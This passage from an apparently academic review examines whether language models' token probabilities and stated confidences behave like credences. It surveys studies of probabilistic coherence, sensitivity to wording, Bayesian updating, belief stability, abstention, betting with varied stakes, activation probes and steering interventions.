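A true completion can have a low token probability because many other words would also fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply the odds of each word by an estimate of how many plausible continuations there are. With 50 plausible continuations, a token probability of 0.02 becomes about 0.5. They treat the result as the probability that the word is an acceptable continuation. They count a model as consistent on an example if its adjusted probabilities satisfy the logical rule better than assigning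 0.5 to everything would.

For negation, this requires one of the two rescaled probabilities to be above 0.5 and the other below it. The models met this requirement on only 16% to 23% of the examples. For implication, the test was whether a model that accepts "dog" also accepts "mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model passed on 80% of these examples and the 12-billion-parameter version on 45%. Larger Llama 3 and Qwen3 models also did worse than smaller ones.

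People who write "A golden retriever is a" continue with "dog" far more often than with "mammal", and any probability given to one word is unavailable to the other. A model that predicts text better should therefore favour "dog" more strongly. Because anything that is a dog is a mammal, this looks like incoherence that grows with scale. The rescaling can't correct it, because it multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor and so never changes which is more probable. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their result is better evidence against treating the probability of a completion as a credence than evidence of incoherent credences.

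Another difficulty is that nobody knows what probabilities the training text of all these models supports. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, avoided this by training a model from scratch on deliberately noisy sentences generated from a database of facts. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to get the exact probabilities that a rational learner should have. When they edited a fact in the language model, the change generalised poorly to related facts, and the model's token probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones.

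This is the cleanest standard of comparison in any of these studies, but the test depends on the editing method. Such edits usually fine-tune a model on a new input and output, and Hase and colleagues question whether a little fine-tuning would engage any process the model has for revising its beliefs. If it doesn't, the incoherence after an edit comes from the edit itself and is weak evidence of how coherent the model was before.

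### Stated probabilities and the law of total probability

The stated confidence of early chatbots broke the rules of probability in a way that resembles human error. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and their combinations. Half were about English weather and half about politics and society. They then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

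$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not-}A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

Expressions computed from the models' answers, like those computed from people's, deviated more from zero when they had more plus signs than minus signs. Zhu and Griffiths explain this as a pull towards 0.5 in the answers. This pull changes average answers in the same way as random misreading does in Costello and Watts's model of human judgement. With a misreading rate of 0.1, the errors cancel in $Z_1$ but leave $Z_3$ at 0.1.

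Under this explanation, coherent credences could produce incoherent answers, but the expressions alone can't confirm it. A model that answered 0.5 for every event would produce the same pattern, with $Z_1$ at 0 and $Z_3$ at 0.5. The explanation also fails for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, which added up to only 0.71 on average across the three labels, whereas a pull towards 0.5 would make the total exceed 1.

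The law of total probability is harder to satisfy than the negation rule, because the model has to reason through something it doesn't know. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested it on the probabilities that seven current models stated after reasoning. In one item, three sources of uncertain reliability disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given the records in the prompt, the probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. Closure has a probability of 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

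$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

Potash asked the model for each probability in a separate conversation and measured the gap between its direct answer and the one implied by its other answers. He measured this gap in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation with wording |
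|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The least coherent model's average gap was about 4.5 times that of the most coherent model. A few large errors can make the persistent gap larger than the average gap, because Potash squares the gaps before averaging them and uses only the items he asked in three wordings.

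On the simpler items that stated every number, all seven models had average gaps of at most 0.055. The largest gaps came from items that described the evidence in words such as "usually" and asked about a claim with several parts, where Gemini's average was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and models were no more coherent when a question's wording led them to reason for longer.

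### The effect of wording

Irrelevant remarks can make a model's stated probabilities much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by adding a note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of their notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way", increased the guaranteed profit, and the largest increases were roughly tenfold.

One of the two most damaging notes said that the requester's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The same note appeared with questions about an event and about its complement, so the requester seemed to have a different opinion in each conversation. A model that took the opinion as evidence could reasonably raise both probabilities. It is harder to justify the effect of a note saying that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, which also increased incoherence. If each answer moved a fifth of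 the way towards 0.7, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for an event and its complement would become 0.38 and 0.70, which add up to 1.08.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count the returns in each range itself and use the proportions as a starting point made them much less coherent. Giving it a news headline about the company also made its answers less coherent.

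Li and colleagues found that wording affects token probabilities too. The token probability of "yes" differed by 0.106 on average between two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "either Y or Z". They did not include plain paraphrases, so we can't tell how much of the larger gap between a statement and its negation comes from the logical relation and how much any change of wording would produce.

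### Random errors and stable ones

Repeating a question shows whether errors are random. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical on all five runs, so averaging the answers reduced the profit only modestly. Li and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.293 in Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. After repeating some of their questions, they estimated that random variation would produce a gap of only 0.006.

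An error that persists when a question is repeated can still be due to the wording, which is the same each time. Potash therefore asked some questions in three ways, beginning with "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". If wording were the only source of error, the gaps would tend to cancel across the three versions. He estimated how much of each gap remained after allowing for the noise left in an average of three versions.

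GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over wordings would therefore help much more with GLM's answers than with Gemini's. Four of the seven models had persistent gaps clearly above zero, although GPT-6.1 Sol's was small.

The persistent gaps mostly differed from item to item, and a general bias in one direction explained little of them, except for GLM's, so a fixed correction would remove very little of them. This is evidence against the idea that a model has coherent credences and reports them with a simple bias. It doesn't rule out more complicated biases, such as one that depends on how many parts a claim has. Potash's three wordings are also very similar, so more varied ones might have cancelled more of the error.

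### Newer models and attempts to improve coherence

The best current models state fairly coherent probabilities, but newer models are not always more coherent than older ones. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models came closer than smaller ones to satisfying the identities they tested. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the most coherent models in Potash's study, had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. But Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also recent, did much worse.

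Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date, with 14 linked events for each. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, although OpenAI released it in August 2025, well before some of the others, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. A claim and its negation would produce the same profits if their probabilities added up to about 1.004 and 1.4, respectively. All of these comparisons use stated confidence, so they don't show whether the token probabilities of newer models are more coherent.

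Researchers have also tried to improve coherence. Betz and Richardson (2023) found that models trained on synthetic text were inconsistent at first but became more coherent as they trained on text they had generated. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against a second network that searches for bets guaranteed to profit at odds set by the model's probabilities. It also proposes scoring the model on questions with known answers, which matters because coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

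Training on probabilities may also help. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev's average gap between a statement and its negation was 0.064, much smaller than either of Qwen3.8-27B's average gaps. But its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design, so we can't tell whether the training caused the smaller gap.

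Correcting a model's answers afterwards has been less successful. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates questions related to the original one and adjusts the stated probabilities to remove opportunities for guaranteed betting profits. It became more consistent on the checks used to adjust it, but not on other checks, and its accuracy did not improve. If the original answers had been noisy signs of one coherent set of credences, reconciling them should have brought the forecasts closer to those credences and made them more consistent on the other checks too. The failure counts against that explanation, although errors biased in the same direction could also have caused it.

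### Incoherence as a sign of error

Models that state more coherent probabilities also tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score was 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. Paleka and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 for some of their checks, especially those involving conditional probabilities, and little or no relation for others. They excluded forecasters that were less accurate than answering 0.5 every time.

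These correlations could arise simply because better models are better at everything. Potash's comparison of answers from the same model avoids this problem. In each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 in log odds as when it was at most 0.1.

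This relation is partly arithmetic, because if a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. Hard items could also increase both the gap and the error. The gap still helps identify which answers to distrust, even when the right answer is unknown. But it doesn't show which of the two answers to prefer. For every model, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one less than half the time.

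The correlation also doesn't show whether the model's credences are the source of the error. If a model's credences were perfectly accurate but its answers added an error to each, large errors would produce both large gaps and inaccurate answers, which is the pattern Potash found. All three studies measured stated confidence, so it remains open whether incoherent token probabilities are a similar warning sign.

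### Beliefs or elicitation

The strongest evidence that elicitation causes some of the incoherence comes from comparing Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities with its stated confidence. The probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to less than 1 by one method and more than 1 by the other. If the model has one credence in each claim, at least one of the methods must distort some of those credences. Li and colleagues also attribute some of the incoherence to the method of measurement.

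Their comparison with Jev supports this reading. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities and Jev's probabilities largely agreed about which labels were likely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the sizes of their gaps had a correlation of only 0.18, so the two systems were mostly incoherent about different things. The label with the highest token probability was correct for 56% of the items, compared with a third for guessing. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities therefore contain information about the labels, mixed with errors that Jev mostly doesn't share. We would expect this if the token probabilities were distorted signs of a sensible underlying state, but it doesn't prove that the state is a credence or that it is coherent.

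When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. So the model can produce coherent probabilities. It may have had them all along and expressed them badly when it saw only one question, or it may have made the numbers fit because it could see them all. The second explanation is also a problem for treating coherence within a single conversation as evidence of credences. Andrews and Sarkar say that their measure describes a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

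In Potash's study, the models had to work out probabilities from records about invented people and places. A gap could therefore be due to a model's poor calculation rather than conflicting beliefs. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 had to estimate what would happen if every battery in a test were charged in a particular way. Both instead gave the result for the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge that way, although they answered all the simpler questions about the same batteries correctly. A person with coherent credences in the simpler claims could make the same mistake.

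We still need a study of token probabilities that uses linked questions in many wordings and compares the same model before and after post-training. Richardson and colleagues tested only pre-trained models, using completions that compete for probability. Li and colleagues tested one post-trained model with one wording of each type of question. For Qwen3.8-27B, their results make distorted measurement a more likely explanation than contradictory credences, but they can't show whether the distortion comes from post-training, the form of the questions or the lack of a stable credence to measure.

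## Tests of response to evidence and influence on action

Coherence tests only compare a model's probabilities with one another, but a credence should also respond to evidence and influence choices. A token probability of 0.999 could be an overconfident credence if it fell after contrary evidence and the model was willing to bet accordingly. A probability that never responded to evidence or affected a decision would be a weak candidate for a credence, even if it obeyed every probability axiom.

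### A worked Bayesian update

Suppose that either Fincher or Tarantino directed a film, and a model has a credence of 0.6 in Fincher, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It then learns that a quiz contestant named Fincher, and that this contestant is right 80% of the time whoever the director is. She would name Fincher with a probability of 0.8 if he directed the film and 0.2 if he didn't, so her answer is four times likelier if he did. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and conditionalisation multiplies the odds by it:

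$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not-}A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}A)}$$

| What the model learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence in Fincher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contestant names Fincher | 4 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Two such contestants independently name Fincher | 16 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Someone who picks a name by tossing a coin says Fincher | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
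| The contestant names Tarantino | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.27 |

A model that favours any name it has just read would shift its probabilities in the right direction in three of these cases. It would fail only the coin-tosser case, so a good test needs worthless evidence as well as strong evidence.

The same evidence should multiply the odds by four wherever they start. A credence of 0.999 should therefore rise to 0.99975, a change that is hard to notice unless we look at the odds.

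The size of the response can also show how a token probability is distorted. Suppose post-training has raised a model's odds to the power 2.5, a distortion that a temperature of 2.5 would undo. The token probability of "Fincher" would start at 0.73 instead of 0.6, and the contestant's answer would raise it to 0.99, multiplying the odds by 32 instead of 4. If the distortion were instead a fixed tendency to say "Fincher" that added a constant to the log odds, the answer would still multiply the odds by 4. A researcher who knows the likelihood ratio could therefore distinguish the two distortions, provided that the model has a credence and updates it correctly.

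### Evidence of varying quality

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests how models' answers and confidence change depending on how informative and reliable the evidence is. It compares stated confidence, token probability and the frequency of sampled answers. The prompt for stated confidence, which follows Tian and colleagues, contains a question, some evidence, and a request for a short best guess and the probability that it is correct. The prompt for the other two methods omits the request for a probability.

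When the evidence was true, the models behaved much as Bayesians would, becoming more confident when it supported a claim. They did not consistently behave this way with other kinds of evidence, and their performance varied with how irrelevant the evidence was. Strong evidence could also make a model very confident in an incorrect answer.

So token probabilities change with evidence, but not always for good reasons. Even success with true evidence is hard to interpret, because if a passage contains the answer, a model can give that answer a high token probability by copying it.

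Another difficulty is that the prompts measure confidence in the model's current best guess, not in a fixed claim. When the contestant names Tarantino, a perfect Bayesian's credence in Fincher falls from 0.6 to 0.27, but her best guess becomes Tarantino, with a credence of 0.73. Her recorded confidence therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.73 after evidence against her original view. To test conditionalisation, a researcher has to follow the probability of one claim throughout. Checking the size of a change, and not just its direction, also requires evidence with a known likelihood ratio, which an ordinary passage of text doesn't have.

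### Belief stability

A belief can be held with high confidence and still be easy to change. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that assigns the same probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

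Dies and colleagues measured this in 12 post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using probes on the models' activations. For each statement, a probe estimates the probabilities that it is true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. They say that the model believes the statement if "true" is the most likely class, and that it suspends belief if "neither" is the most likely.

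They then have a probe assess sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a belief and x is any other statement that the model doesn't disbelieve. The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which the "true" probability of the whole sentence stays above a threshold:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that subject. With three classes, t can be as low as about a third.

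| | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability (median model) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in stability that belief probability predicts | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Typical adjustment needed for coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

The probability of a belief alone therefore predicts less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the remaining variation is systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. But the correlations between models were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, and some of the agreement could come from the wording, since all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

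Stability does not test Bayesian updating, because Dies and colleagues use a logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. If the probabilities are coherent by the standards of that logic, the conditional's "true" probability can never exceed that of P alone, whereas good evidence for P should raise a Bayesian's credence in it. The probability can also fall when x has no bearing on P. Suppose P has a "true" probability of 0.9 and an unrelated statement x has a "false" probability of 0.4. The conditional then gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which would count against the stability of P if the threshold were 0.6. Dies and colleagues chose this estimate deliberately and also tried one that corrects for the effect. The two ranked beliefs similarly, but the corrected scores were closer together and nearer to 1, so the ranking is more informative than a figure such as 0.88.

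They also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and then had a simulated user challenge the answer three times. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the median differences were only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. The measure counts movement in either direction, so the results don't show that the less stable beliefs were more likely to collapse.

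### Declining to answer

Someone who is unsure of an answer should be more willing to decline the question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether token probabilities predict this willingness in language models. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the option each model chose. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The fifth option can't have affected the recorded probabilities because it was added later. The test therefore shows whether a probability from one prompt predicts a decision in another, which addresses part of Goldstein's objection that token probabilities lack the role of beliefs.

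Confidence, as measured by token probabilities, predicted abstention in all four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues first corrected its token probabilities with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on separate questions. When the corrected probability was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o's chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a probability of about 0.77. The prompt had urged caution, so that threshold partly reflects the instructions. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, of how easily a search could find relevant information, or of the question's topic and wording.

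The corrected probabilities predicted abstention much better than the raw ones, with an R² of 0.153 against 0.063. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that correction brings the numbers closer to the language model's internal confidence. But the improvement may instead come from their statistical model, which assumes that each step of 0.01 in probability has the same effect on the log odds of abstaining. That assumption is poor when most of the raw values are bunched near 1, and using the log odds of the raw probabilities might have worked nearly as well. Under either explanation, the extreme values contained information about what the language model would do, though even the corrected probabilities left most of its decisions unexplained.

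In another version, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. A model that followed the instruction and whose credence matched its corrected token probability would start abstaining once the threshold exceeded that probability. DeepSeek's model responded about as strongly to a change in confidence as to an equal change in the threshold. GPT-4o responded 1.8 times as strongly to confidence as to the threshold, and it was very cautious. When its corrected probability was 0.80, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

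GPT-4o may have had a credence of 0.80 and been too reluctant to answer, or it may have had a credence of 0.46 and followed the instruction exactly. The correction can't show which is true, because it fits token probabilities to the model's accuracy, not to its credences.

The models also differed in whether they would abstain at all, and token probabilities can hardly guide abstention in a model that almost never abstains. Kumaran and colleagues left out a Llama model that declined only 4% of the questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B mostly did not follow the instructed thresholds until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

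### Bets with varied stakes

Varying the stakes makes it easier to tell a model's confidence from its caution. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used the probabilities the models stated, so their results are only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

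They presented the same decision in three ways. A bet might win r points if the event happens and lose one point if it doesn't. A model with credence p should accept if

$$pr - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With r = 2, the model should accept when the probability is above 33.3%. In another prompt, Smolin and Wilder told the model to act if the probability was above 33.3%, and in a third they told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The correct choice is the same under all three prompts, which they repeated for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

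For the most capable models, the single hidden belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from some answers predicted the others well. Given two cases in which a model had responded differently, the prediction put them in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. The predictions also held up for areas and ways of framing the decision that they had not used to fit the statistical model. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely.

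This is better evidence for credences than coherence alone, because the same number has to fit both what a model writes and what it chooses. It doesn't prove that the number is a credence, since a simple formula that computed a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with each threshold would pass the same test. Interpretationists might accept that even the formula has something like a belief about the patient, while mentalists would want to know more about what is inside the model. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

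They also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for probabilities several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from ones that followed different reasoning. A researcher who compares a token probability from one conversation with a bet from another may therefore find a mismatch even if the model is consistent within each conversation.

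### Probes on internal activations

Token probabilities and stated confidences are both outputs. Probes are a rival measure that uses the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In the simplest kind, a researcher records the activations h at one layer while the model reads a statement, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

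is high for true statements and low for false ones. She then applies the same weights to new statements.

A probe avoids some problems of bridge principles because it doesn't require sorting synonyms or hedges. But its scale comes from the researcher's labels. If a model firmly believes a false statement, a measure of belief should give that statement a high value, yet training the probe on truth labels pushes it to give a low one.

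Early probes, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, also failed on the negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann tried. Later researchers have trained probes on negated statements. About half of the statements in Dies and colleagues' data are negated, and their probe also has a class for statements that are neither true nor false. Training on negated statements removes the most obvious cause of the early failures, but a probe could still fail on other kinds of sentences missing from its training data.

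The newer probes give fairly coherent numbers. For any model and subject, at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities for two statements and a conditional were exactly coherent, but small adjustments were usually enough to make them so. A simpler probe, based on the average activations for each class, produced larger departures from coherence and a less consistent link with behaviour. Two methods of reading activations can therefore assign different credences to the same model, a problem similar to that of wording.

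Probes and token probabilities agree in part. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered, to predict its confidence rather than the truth. The probes explained 58% of the variation in its corrected token probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. These two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the models they tested, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. They conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state. If so, there may be no fact about which number is the model's credence, because its decisions draw on more than one kind of confidence.

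The activations were no better than the corrected token probabilities at showing which answers were right (AUROC 0.59 and 0.62, respectively). This counts against the idea that Gemma had information about the right answers that its token probabilities didn't reflect, at least on these questions. The result doesn't show how often a probe trained to distinguish true claims from false ones would disagree with the probability of "Yes" about the same claims.

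### When the information is there but the action doesn't follow

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's probed beliefs with its actions in a setting where they knew the right move. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small text grid, collecting a key to open a door on the way to a goal. Probes estimated the model's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues then inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value the model lost by not making the best move given the beliefs that the probes detected.

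The average gap between belief and action was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes' accuracy in identifying the exact square fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. The smaller gap therefore didn't come from a more accurate representation of the grid, or at least not one that the probes could detect.

These gaps depend heavily on the inferred values, which predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also inferred the values separately for the two stages, so part of the fall could come from the change in those values. A more direct sign of a gap is that in three cases the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked.

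They also tracked the probability of each move during the reasoning by making the model choose before it had finished. The probability of the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only the points before the model had stated its decision in the reasoning. Near-certainty after reasoning therefore doesn't always come from copying an answer already stated there. However, the probability of a move reflects the model's preferences as well as its beliefs, and changes in its reported beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the move it favoured.

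### What intervention adds to correlation

A token probability could predict abstention without any credence causing either. For example, a question about a famous person might raise the probability of one answer and separately lower the probability of "abstain". Kumaran and colleagues' controls for difficulty and topic make this less likely, but the better test is to change the internal state and see whether abstention changes.

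They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 questions it had answered confidently, and subtracted the average over 25 it had answered with little confidence. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it from them. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest addition and 66.5% with the strongest subtraction. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest subtraction to 53.7% with the strongest addition.

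This shows that the activations Kumaran and colleagues changed affect the decision, but it is less clear that those activations represent confidence in an answer. They picked the confident questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the difference in activations they added may represent a readiness to answer instead of a judgement about which answer is right. They also calculated that 67% of the effect on abstention went through a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that option was "abstain". The shift in probability is therefore almost the same as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain. Computing the difference in activations from the original questions, which had no option to abstain, would have made the test stronger.

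When Okcu and colleagues inserted the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's activations during reasoning gave them only limited control over the move, even though probes could read much of the relevant information from those activations. The model may hardly use the information the probes found, or the edits may have missed other places where the model stores the same information.

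An intervention on a credence would also have to be specific. Kumaran and colleagues added the same numbers for every question, which can make a model more confident in its answers generally but can't change its credence in one claim alone. If a researcher could strengthen only whatever represents the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, "Yes" should become more probable when she asks whether he did and less probable when she asks whether he did not. The model should also accept worse odds on a bet that he did, while its answers about unrelated films stay the same. A general tendency to agree would instead raise the probability of "Yes" after both questions, and a general boldness would make the model more willing to bet on everything.
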